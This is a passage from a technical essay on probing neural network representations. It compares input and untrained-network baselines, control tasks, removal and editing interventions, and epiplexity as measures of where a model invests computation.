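A weighted sum of the three units separates the two labels, so the linear gain over the input is the full 1 bit. The units are not specific to XOR, since a probe with other weights can compute any of the sixteen functions of two bits from them.

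This works because a ReLU unit that is zero for some of the four inputs and positive for others breaks the equality above. A unit whose two weights and constant are drawn from a standard normal distribution breaks it about 45% of the time. One such unit is enough in a network that also passes the original bits along, so eight random units make XOR linearly readable in over 99% of draws.

Random units and a linear probe together form a nonlinear predictor on the input, and only the probe is trained. Zhang and Bowman connect untrained baselines to reservoir computing, in which engineers fix a random network and train only the readout, for tasks such as speech recognition. The number of units limits this method, because a layer needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 of them to make every function of k bits linearly readable. That is three units for two bits and over a million for twenty.

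### Random mixing of context

Random layers also bring context into a word's vector. In the embedding layer, "love" has the same vector in "they love music" as in "love is blind". An untrained recurrent network reads one word at a time and uses random matrices to combine each word's vector with the network's previous state. When it reaches "love" in the first sentence, its state contains a scrambled trace of "they". The matrices are the same for every sentence, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn that "love" is a verb when this trace is present.

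Zhang and Bowman tested this by training probes to identify a word's neighbours from its hidden state. Probes did better on untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. Probes still predicted grammatical labels better from the trained networks, so that advantage can't come from storing the neighbouring words more completely.

### How large the untrained gain is

The following accuracies, in percent, are for Zhang and Bowman's untrained network and their language model trained on 63 million sentences. Each column for a whole network shows the accuracy from that network's best layer above the embeddings.

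| Target | Share of labelled sentences used | Untrained embeddings | Untrained network | Trained network | Untrained minus embeddings | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 90.2 | 93.7 | 96.9 | +3.5 | +3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.3 | 90.5 | 96.1 | +2.2 | +5.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 79.1 | 74.5 | 94.8 | −4.6 | +20.3 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | +13.8 | +7.7 |
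| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | +8.7 | +13.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 59.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | +1.6 | +23.0 |

The untrained network shows nearly two thirds of the supertag gain when the probe is trained on all the labels, but almost none when it is trained on 1% of them. Zhang and Bowman attribute this difference to the probe memorising which combinations of words go with which tags, which it can't do with few labels.

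Training can also lower a probe's score. After one network was trained on a million sentences to predict the sentences before and after each one, a probe on its second layer identified parts of speech with 44.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% when the layer had random weights.

Voita and Titov made a similar comparison with ELMo, using codelength, which reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as its errors. They kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. These are the online codelengths, in kilobits, for the first contextual layer.

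| Target | Embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer | Saved by random layer | Further saved by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 168 | 102 |
| Dependency label | 175 | 106 | 74 | 69 | 32 |
| Phrase type | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 68 | 511 |
| Semantic role | 381 | 365 | 212 | 16 | 153 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60 | 65 | 51 | −5 | 14 |

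A random layer produces most of the gain for part of speech and dependency labels, but very little of it for phrase types and semantic roles. Its share also depends on the unit of measurement. For dependency labels, accuracy rises from 80.9% to 90.3% with the random layer and to 94.0% with the trained one, so the random layer produces 72% of the gain. Its share is 68% when code length is measured in kilobits. Voita and Titov also report how many times shorter each code is than a uniform code. This ratio rises from 6.4 to 10.5 with the random layer and to 15.1 with the trained one, which puts the random layer's share at 47%. They conclude from these ratios that the random layers are closer to the embeddings than to the trained layers on all seven of their tasks, but in kilobits the random layers are closer to the trained layers on three of the seven.

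These language models are old, and newer results mostly show a larger contribution from training. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT. Its nonlinear probes misclassified 26.2% of squares on a randomly initialised network and 1.7% on the trained one, according to Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Training therefore removed over nine tenths of the errors. The untrained network's 73.8% accuracy is also lower than the 80% that Garg's disc-placement baseline reached, although on different games. An untrained network can thus be a weaker baseline than a good description of the input, so a probe that beats the untrained network may not beat the input baseline.

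Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, at several points in its training. Each probe classified whether a piece of Python was playing a given role, such as "for" starting a loop, or appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment or a name. The text at the probed position is nearly always the same in both cases, so a probe on its embedding alone should score near 50%. Across 164 constructs, the median accuracy of linear probes on the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) was 65.3% before training and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens.

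Wilam also probed the untrained network's hidden units, which come after a nonlinear step, for 31 of the constructs. The median was 80.2%. Random nonlinear features probably explain part of this difference, but the hidden layer is also wider and the two sets of constructs differ.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies a random-weight control to a method that finds interpretable features in individual dimensions. An untrained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.608, where chance is 0.50, and the trained model scored 0.801. Mistral 7B scored 0.679 untrained and 0.844 trained. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections. If so, those scores reflect structure that the random layers preserved rather than created.

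### Dividing a score into three parts

For one probe family and one score, the results above fit a simple identity:

Perf(φ(X)) = Perf(B) + [Perf(φ₀(X)) − Perf(B)] + [Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(φ₀(X))]

The first term is the input score, the second is what the random architecture adds, and the third is what training adds. The probe gain is the sum of the second and third terms. For supertags with all the labels, the three terms sum to 71.6 + 13.8 + 7.7 = 93.1.

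The identity holds only if every term uses the same probe family. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on a trained ELMo layer and an untrained recurrent network to predict which word each word depends on. With bilinear probes, accuracy was 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on the trained layer, so training added 9.8 points. With neural probes, it was 86.5% and 92.5%, so training added 6.0 points. Subtracting the untrained bilinear score from the trained neural score would give 12.6 points, of which 6.6 come from switching to a stronger probe on the untrained network.

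The part of the gain due to the architecture is especially sensitive to the probe family, because random layers and a stronger probe can make the same information decodable. In the two-bit example, the three random units add 1 bit with linear probes but nothing with quadratic probes, which can already read XOR from the input.

Even within one family, the parts are differences between scores, not components of the trained network. Training replaces the random weights, so the trained network may no longer contain the features that helped the untrained one. The two networks may also get different items right. If training turned the three random units into a single unit that computes a AND b, the linear V-information about XOR would fall from 1 bit to 0.311 bits. The architecture's part would be 1 bit and training's part −0.689 bits, even though the trained unit helps predict XOR.

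### Control tasks and selectivity

Unlike input baselines and untrained networks, which change what the probe reads, Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the trained network and replace the labels with a random tag for each word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so it subtracts the probe's ability to identify words and memorise their tags. If a word is missing from the training data, the probe can get its tag right only by chance. Apart from these chance successes, control-task accuracy cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in training.

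Hewitt and Liang proposed selectivity as a complement to untrained baselines and measured both. Their untrained network takes ELMo's trained word embeddings as input. The linear probes' results for part of speech are below, in percent.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

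A probe on ELMo's second layer predicts part of speech only 0.3 points more accurately than a probe on the untrained network, which suggests that training did almost nothing for this task. But its selectivity is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe on this layer can rely less on word identity, so it must be using something the network learned. That is a reasonable reading of the two accuracies together, but 10.5 of the 10.8 points come from the random tags becoming harder to predict, and a network could achieve that just by making words harder to tell apart. High selectivity is therefore informative only when accuracy on the real tags has not dropped.

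Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalise probes for memorising. Each word has a random but fixed tag, so the ideal solution is a table of words and tags, and a probe that can learn this table has lower selectivity. But memorisation is also a large part of the real task. In Zhang and Bowman's data, assigning each word its most frequent tag is correct 89.9% of the time. The objection is even stronger for a perfect probe. On words seen in training, it would predict every random tag correctly from any representation that identifies the word, so its selectivity on those words could never be positive, whatever the network had learned.

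Random-tag accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe, either. In the table above, it varies by over ten points between representations within the same probe family. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a method that prompts a language model for the label instead of training a classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether random labels guarantee that the score comes from the probe alone.

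Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks are equivalent to the control functions of Pimentel and colleagues, which change the representation. But their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, and Hewitt and Liang's tags are not, because each word determines its tag. Zhu and Rudzicz also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings in two ways, by selectivity measured in accuracy and by gain measured in cross-entropy. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this agreement because they found similar correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy rankings under a single criterion. All of these correlations are weak, so the experiment does little to show that the methods are interchangeable.

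Control tasks are more convincing when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run of the model. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn each position's success rate, so subtracting its score is much like subtracting the score of an input baseline given only the position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

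### Choosing a fair untrained network

Calling a network "untrained" doesn't specify, among other things, the size of its random weights. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) varies this scale, σ, around the usual default of 0.02. In a typical transformer, each block adds its output to the vector it receives. If the block normalises its input and then applies two weight matrices with a ReLU between them and no bias terms, dividing every weight by ten divides its output by a hundred. An untrained network with very small weights therefore hardly changes its embeddings, so the architecture appears to add nothing. If the weights are very large, the random output is much larger than the word's own vector.

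The same σ can also describe different initialisations. In one set of the paper's runs, only the matrices are random, and the normalisation multipliers are set to 1. In another, the multipliers are also drawn at random with scale σ, so at the default σ they are typically about fifty times smaller. The most natural control is the trained network's own initialisation, because the comparison then measures what training changed.

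The distribution of the random weights can matter as well as their scale. For example, a wide enough control with the ±1 weights that make parity linearly readable would show the full gain. Spiridonov and colleagues found that the distribution mattered much less in their reconstruction tests on image classifiers. Switching from default random weights to orthogonal ones typically changed R² by 0.004 to 0.014 and never reversed the sign of a network's average difference between trained and random layers.

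That average difference was negative in 10 of their 13 networks, so trained layers usually preserved less of their input than random ones. Spiridonov and colleagues also copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. In ResNet50, training's overall effect on R² was −0.003, but copying the directions in which the trained weights stretch their input (their singular vectors) raised R² by 0.035, and copying how much they stretch it lowered R² by 0.021. A training effect near zero can therefore result from larger changes that offset each other.

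Researchers also have to decide which layers to randomise. Spiridonov and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and fed it the same activations as the trained layer, which isolates what that layer's weights contribute. Randomising every layer instead measures the effect of training the whole path from the input. The two results can differ a lot in a deep network, because a random layer may do well on features from earlier trained layers.

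If the control keeps the trained embeddings, the input score includes part of what the network learned. Voita and Titov kept them, and Zhang and Bowman randomised them. For supertags, the choice hardly matters with all the labels: trained embeddings score 72.0% and random ones 71.6%. With 1% of the labels, the scores are 67.5% and 59.3%, so the input score would include about eight points of learning if the control kept the trained embeddings. Reporting both scores separates what training adds to the embeddings from what it adds in the later layers.

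*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps the embeddings and randomises everything between them and the output 100 times, which shows how much the untrained score varies between draws. If a trained network beats all 100, a simple rank test gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. In one of the paper's experiments, passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R², to about 0.38 at the last layer. If the trained network were compared only with that last random layer, part of its advantage would come from avoiding this loss. Readers can see this only if the embedding score is reported beside the untrained one.

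## Which measures could show what a model invests computation in?

A network does not necessarily invest computation in a target just because the target is easier to read from the trained network than from its input or from an untrained copy. Investing computation could mean that the network does work that makes the target readable, that training selected for this work, that the work takes up a measurable share of the network's layers, parameters or operations, or that the network's output depends on the result.

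One of these claims can be true when another is false. A random layer can perform computation that training did not select, and an input bit that is only copied can control the output without any computation. The table shows whether each of four scores supports each claim, assuming the baseline is the full input in the format the network receives.

| Score | The network does work that makes the target readable | Training selected for that work | The work takes a measurable share of the network | The output depends on it |
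|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe gain | Yes if positive, for that probe family; zero rules nothing out | No | No | No |
| Conditional gain | Yes if positive, but the work may produce only an ingredient of the target | No | No | No |
| Codelength difference | Yes if positive, for that learner and number of labels | No | No, because it counts bits and not operations | No |
| Normalised score (share of headroom) | Only if the floor and the probe score come from the same probe family | No | No, because trivial work can recover all the headroom | No |

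Adding an untrained-network baseline doesn't settle the second claim, because the extra readability could be a side effect of learning something else.

### Gains that do not follow cost

The following counterexamples are the author's own. As the parity examples showed, a linear gain of 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no target allows, can come from a cheap function or a costly one. For XOR, a network needs only one ReLU unit:

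a XOR b = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

A computation that takes many operations can also produce a tiny gain. Suppose the input contains a bit a, ten flag bits and 1,000 further bits, all random. The target equals a unless all ten flags are 1, in which case it equals a XOR the parity of the 1,000 bits. Always predicting a is right for 2,047 of every 2,048 inputs. A linear probe can't do better, because flipping a always flips the label, so giving weight to the other bits doesn't help. The probe's cross-entropy is 0.006 bits.

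A network that gets every label right needs about a thousand operations, but its gain over the input baseline is at most 0.006 bits, or 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Over 10,000 labels, ignoring the extra codelength from learning, the codelength difference is about 61 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for XOR. The normalised score is 100% in both cases.

Features that training never rewarded can also have large gains. Suppose a network is trained only to compute a AND b, and its representation also keeps a and b. A linear probe can then read a XOR b from the representation, for a gain of 1 bit, as in the earlier two-bit example.

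Finally, a network could do a lot of work on a target without making it readable to a probe. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data while keeping every intermediate result encrypted. An ordinary probe would find nothing at any step. Such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, so this is a limiting case and not a realistic account of trained networks.

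### A lower bound on cost

It is sometimes possible to infer a minimum cost from readability. The derivation below is also the author's own, not a published theorem.

Choose a measure of cost that adds up when one computation follows another, such as the number of operations. Suppose that no predictor of cost s or less reaches loss ε from the input X, but that a probe of cost c reaches loss ε from φ(X). Let t be the cost of computing φ(X). Then:

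1. Running the network up to φ(X) and applying the probe is itself a way to predict the target from X.
2. This combined predictor costs t + c and reaches loss ε.
3. Every predictor that reaches loss ε from X costs more than s, so t + c > s.

Therefore

t > s − c

The parity of 1,000 random bits is an example where the number of operations needed is known. If each operation combines two values, a predictor with 998 operations can use at most 999 of the bits. The parity is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when any bit is missing, so this predictor's loss is at least 1 bit. If a representation contains the parity, reading it takes no operations. The bound then implies that computing the representation took more than 998 operations, and 999 are enough to compute the parity.

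The bound can also be shown on a graph. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity. Suppose a researcher measures complexity in operations and plots accuracy against it, with one curve for probes on the input and another for probes on the representation. The probe gain is then the vertical distance between the curves at a chosen complexity, and the bound is the horizontal distance at a chosen accuracy.

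The bound is hard to use because its first assumption covers every possible predictor, and failing to train a good baseline doesn't prove that none exists. In the parity experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, networks with a hidden layer of about 300 units stayed at chance on about 30 bits, although 30 suitably chosen ReLU units can compute any of those parities. Inferring from the failed training that the parity needs more than 300 units would overstate the number required at least tenfold. For the targets that people usually probe, such as truth or sentiment, researchers have only failed attempts to train a good baseline.

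The probe's computation also weakens the bound. A linear probe that uses 3,072 activations to distinguish ten emotions performs 30,720 multiplications, so the bound is uninformative unless every predictor that uses less computation on the text fails.

Even a valid bound applies to the whole representation, not only to the part that concerns the target. A network that counts the ones among 1,000 bits has done most of the computation needed to determine their parity, whether most of them are ones, and whether the number of ones is divisible by three. Each target may have its own bound, but adding the bounds would count the same computation several times.

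The measure of computation also matters. If a network has memorised the coordinates of towns, a baseline may fail only because it lacks that knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence of how many operations the task needs.

### By-products of training

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether training selects for a property by making that property useless for the task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the encoders for tense, using ordinary sentences in the past and present.

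A tense probe reached 82.8% accuracy on an encoder trained only on past-tense sentences, and 82.9% on the same encoder trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Chance was 50%. The gain over chance therefore did not depend on whether tense was useful for the task.

Much of the tense information came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text. When the same type of encoder started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy was 61.4% instead of 82.5%. Training the embeddings may well have selected for tense, so the experiment shows only that an encoder can encode tense without its later training selecting for it. But Ravichander and colleagues found that encoders without pretrained embeddings still encode properties their task doesn't require. In synthetic tasks, encoders even retained features that were random noise with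 respect to the task.

A language model makes this question harder, because a feature that seems useless for the next word may help with a later one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates these possibilities by dividing the training gradient at a position into three parts:

- The direct part comes from predicting the next token and passes through the activations at that position.
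- Pre-caching comes from later predictions that use the same activations through attention.
- Circuit sharing comes from predictions that don't use those activations but change the same weights.

If a feature develops through pre-caching, training has reinforced it for its use at a later position. If it develops only through circuit sharing, the network computes it at the current position because the same weights are useful at other positions. Blocking one part of the gradient during training is a more direct way to distinguish these cases than probing the trained network.

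### Locating the work

Interventions can help show which parts of a network produce and carry a result. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that goes through six "latent steps" before it answers. In these steps it passes on vectors instead of written words. Its task was to compute

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

and to answer with s₃. The intermediate result, s₂, was readable at all six steps, and a linear probe's confidence in it approached 100%.

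Liang and Pan then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and copied in activations from a run with the correct x₂. Copying the activations after the second layer at the marker just before the first latent step restored every answer. Recovery was around 80% at the first step and around 70% at the second step in the earlier layers, and it was zero at later steps. Counting the steps where s₂ is readable would therefore overstate how much of the process works on it, because the later steps may only be carrying a finished result.

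The later steps may still be used, however. In another test, the answer position could read from only one latent step at a time, and any one of the first four recovered most of the accuracy. Copying activations into the third or fourth step probably failed because the first two still supplied the wrong value. When several positions hold the same information, a failed intervention at one of them doesn't show that it is unused.

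This experiment locates computation by step and layer, but it does not measure what share of the parameters or operations the model uses to compute s₂. To measure that share, researchers would need to find a set of components sufficient to compute s₂ and check which other results the model computes with the same components.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses linguistic properties to predict words. Their method trains a linear probe for a property, removes from the activations the directions the probe uses, and repeats until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicts words from what remains. The control removes the same number of random directions.

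The table gives accuracies in percent for predicting hidden words, BERT's training task. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicted 57.0% of hidden words in the data used for the first three properties and 57.7% in the data used for the others.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
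| Dependency label | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Probes are about equally accurate for broad parts of speech and for phrase starts. But removing parts of speech lowers BERT's performance by 21 points more than random removal does, while removing phrase starts lowers it by less than one point. The result for dependency labels doesn't show whether BERT uses them, because the method removed all 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors.

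Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing a property when the words were visible, but they tested only six properties and could have missed a correlation. The contrast between parts of speech and phrase starts is better evidence. It applies to the last layer, though, and they suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

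Removing a property can mislead if it leaves some of the property behind or damages other properties, according to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). The paper calls the corresponding requirements completeness and selectivity, but this selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure. Linear interventions were more reliable in later layers, and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. A small effect after linear removal in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a property.

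### Editing a property

Changing a property and checking whether the output changes to match is a more specific test than removing it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite four earlier studies that changed Othello-GPT's next move by editing its internal representation of the board. Unlike probe accuracy, these results support the claim that the predicted move depends on the encoded board. The paper also describes work that traced the rule for trapping discs to particular neurons, concentrated in the fifth and sixth of the eight layers. That work comes closer to showing where the computation happens, though the same neurons might also serve other purposes.

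An accurate probe doesn't necessarily identify the best direction to edit. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector with a few active features. Some features that closely matched the probe's direction had little effect on the model's answers. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing those that best matched the probe.

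*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a similar study of the language model Minerva-7B, has less decisive results. Its probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, and the paper concludes that the probe's direction doesn't engage the mechanism behind the model's false answers. But at the probe's best layer, intervening along that direction succeeded in 18 of 29 cases, seven fewer than with the paper's own method, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.118).

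Interventions also inherit a bias from the methods used to choose their targets. Lampinen and colleagues point out in *Representation biases* that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found by probing or similar methods. A strong intervention on one feature may also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making that feature look like the only cause.

### Discarding input detail

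*When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) proposes the functional information bottleneck to rule out representations that merely copy the input. A representation must be sufficient, meaning that a probe can recover the target from it, and minimal, meaning that a probe can't recover input details that the target doesn't require.

The idea adapts the classical information bottleneck, which seeks the representation r that minimises I(X;r) while keeping enough information about the target. Mutual information is hard to estimate in neural networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel use the losses of trained probes instead. These losses depend on the decoder, as do the reconstruction scores that Spiridonov and colleagues report for image networks.

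The main experiments use networks that combine uncertain signals. In one task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond with varying reliability to the same hidden quantity, which the network estimates. The probe's target is the posterior, the probabilities of the quantity's possible values given the signals. Other researchers had shown that such a network's hidden layer could be reused, without retraining, in a larger network that combines three signals. But Kalburge and Lengyel show that the larger network does equally well if the hidden layer is a "copycat" that only repeats its input.

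The posterior could be predicted well from their trained networks, but the networks retained about as much input detail as the copycat. Recurrent networks that estimated a changing quantity from a series of noisy measurements discarded some detail, though less than the best possible method would. Even shrinking the hidden layer to five units did not produce minimal representations.

These results are good evidence against the claim that the networks reduce their input to a posterior. The networks could still have done computation on the target, because a network can compute a result and also keep its input. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker version of the test, which only requires the posterior to be readable from a linear part of the representation. Their networks didn't consistently pass that test either.

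Large models rarely discard much of their input in the layers that people usually probe. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states could also recover the sphere's size and material and the colours of background objects, usually with near-perfect accuracy. These hidden states would fail the strict test for every property, including the one the model had just used to answer the question. The functional information bottleneck is therefore most useful for checking whether a particular layer or small circuit has reduced its input to a result.

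### Hard features can leave small traces

How much of a representation a feature takes up is also an unreliable measure of investment. It can be almost the reverse of how much work the feature requires, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a four-layer network on 32 input bits to output the value of one bit, which is easy, and the parity of four others, which is hard. The network learned both perfectly.

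In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature only about 5%. The easy feature's share grew while the network was learning the hard one. The network used both features, since adding or subtracting either one's direction flipped the corresponding answer without affecting the other, although the hard feature's answer flipped with a smaller change to the activations.

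Linear probe gain ranks the two features in the opposite order from explained variance, with 0 bits for the easy feature and 1 bit for the hard one. In this case, that order correctly reflects which feature requires more computation, but the gain can't show how much more.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in many ways. The gap disappeared when they kept this training order and measured the variance explained by every pattern of the bits the hard feature depends on. Some image networks with residual connections showed the reverse bias, in that shape explained more variance than colour although it was slower to learn.

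### Epiplexity

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, seems closer to the idea of investment because it sets a limit on the observer's computing time. As in the conditional form described earlier, it depends on the program P that runs within time T and minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The program's length, |P|, is the epiplexity S_T(X), and the expected number of bits for the data is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X).

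Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from its starting state:

| Rule | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | A simple pattern, quickly |
| 30 | Low | High | Almost nothing |
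| 54 | High | Medium | Partial regularities, gradually |

Simulating any of these rules for 48 steps takes about the same amount of computation, so epiplexity doesn't measure how much computation produced the data. It can even fall when the observer uses more computation. In another experiment with rule 54, a model with enough computing time could work through the intermediate states one by one, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. The model had probably switched from a long list of learned shortcuts to a short program that takes longer to run.

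Applying epiplexity to a representation requires deciding what the data are. If they are the activations, S_T(φ(X)) measures how much structure an observer could learn from them, but it does not depend on a target. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) illustrates this problem, because it uses an approximation of epiplexity based on how variance spreads across the dimensions of a representation, and two representations can have the same spread but differ in how useful they are for a task. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead defines the epiplexity of an agent's internal state as its mutual information with the environment. Applied to activations, this definition would again give every one-to-one representation the same score.

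The conditional form does name a target, so a natural comparison is

S_T(Y|X) − S_T(Y|φ(X))

the amount of program that the observer no longer needs once it has the representation. However, if T is too short to predict the target from the input, the best program simply guesses, and S_T(Y|X) is close to zero. The difference would then be about zero even if the representation contained the finished answer. Adding the time-bounded entropies to both sides fixes this, but the result is essentially a codelength difference for an observer with a time limit. It still counts bits of program and data. For instance, a program for the parity of a million bits is hardly longer than one for a thousand, although it runs for a thousand times as long.

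The time limit T may be a more useful measure. A researcher could raise T until H_T(Y|X) falls below a chosen loss. If there is enough data that program length matters little, the largest T at which the loss stays too high would serve as s in the cost bound. But researchers estimate H_T from the best networks they manage to train, so a better network could always lower the estimated T.

Some researchers hope that epiplexity will predict which training data produce useful representations. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) tested a related score on two artificial datasets. Dataset A had highly regular background text, but only 10% of its sequences contained the cue that determined the label. Dataset B had simpler background text and the cue in 95% of sequences. A scored better for all three random seeds, but probes tested on new kinds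 of background text were more accurate with B for two of the three seeds.

Li's score was almost entirely the negative of the model's best validation loss. Finzi and colleagues associate loss with time-bounded entropy, and they measure epiplexity by how far the loss falls during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that their estimates would have favoured A. Finzi and colleagues do agree with the broader point, since epiplexity measures the amount of structure regardless of what the structure is about.

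### Testing all four claims on one network

The following design is the author's own. It uses Othello-GPT, and the target is which player owns each disc, labelled as "mine" or "theirs".

To show that the network's computation makes ownership readable, researchers would train linear probes on every layer and on the complete move list in the network's own format. They would also train increasingly large predictors on the moves and report the loss and number of operations for each. A positive linear gain would support the claim.

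The bound on computation would add little here, because a short program can work out the board. A move can affect at most the 27 squares in line with it, so 60 moves require at most 1,620 look-ups. The network has about 25 million parameters and uses roughly that many multiplications for each move. It may use far more computation than necessary to work out ownership, and the bound would not reveal this.

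Testing for selection requires a second set of networks with the same architecture, games and starting weights but a different task, such as listing the empty squares, which requires no knowledge of captures. If ownership is about equally readable in both sets across, say, ten random seeds, it is probably a by-product. If it is much more readable in the networks that predict legal moves, training on legal moves selected for something that makes ownership readable. Further training runs that block the gradient from later moves would show whether that selection depends on those moves.

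Researchers would estimate the share of the network involved by replacing the activations of attention heads and neurons with their averages, and searching for the smallest set of these components that must be left intact to keep the ownership probe's loss below a fixed level. They would report that set's share of the layers, parameters and operations. This would be an upper limit on the share required for the readout, because a better search might find a smaller set. Repeating the search for other targets, such as which squares are empty, would show how much the sets for different targets overlap.

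Finally, researchers would edit a layer's activations to change a disc's encoded owner, choosing cases where the new owner makes some moves legal and others illegal. They would check that a separately trained probe decodes the new owner and that other squares stay the same. As controls, they would make random edits of the same size and edit discs whose owner doesn't affect the legal moves. If the network's predictions shift to the moves that are legal on the edited board, but not under the controls, its output depends on the ownership encoded at that layer.
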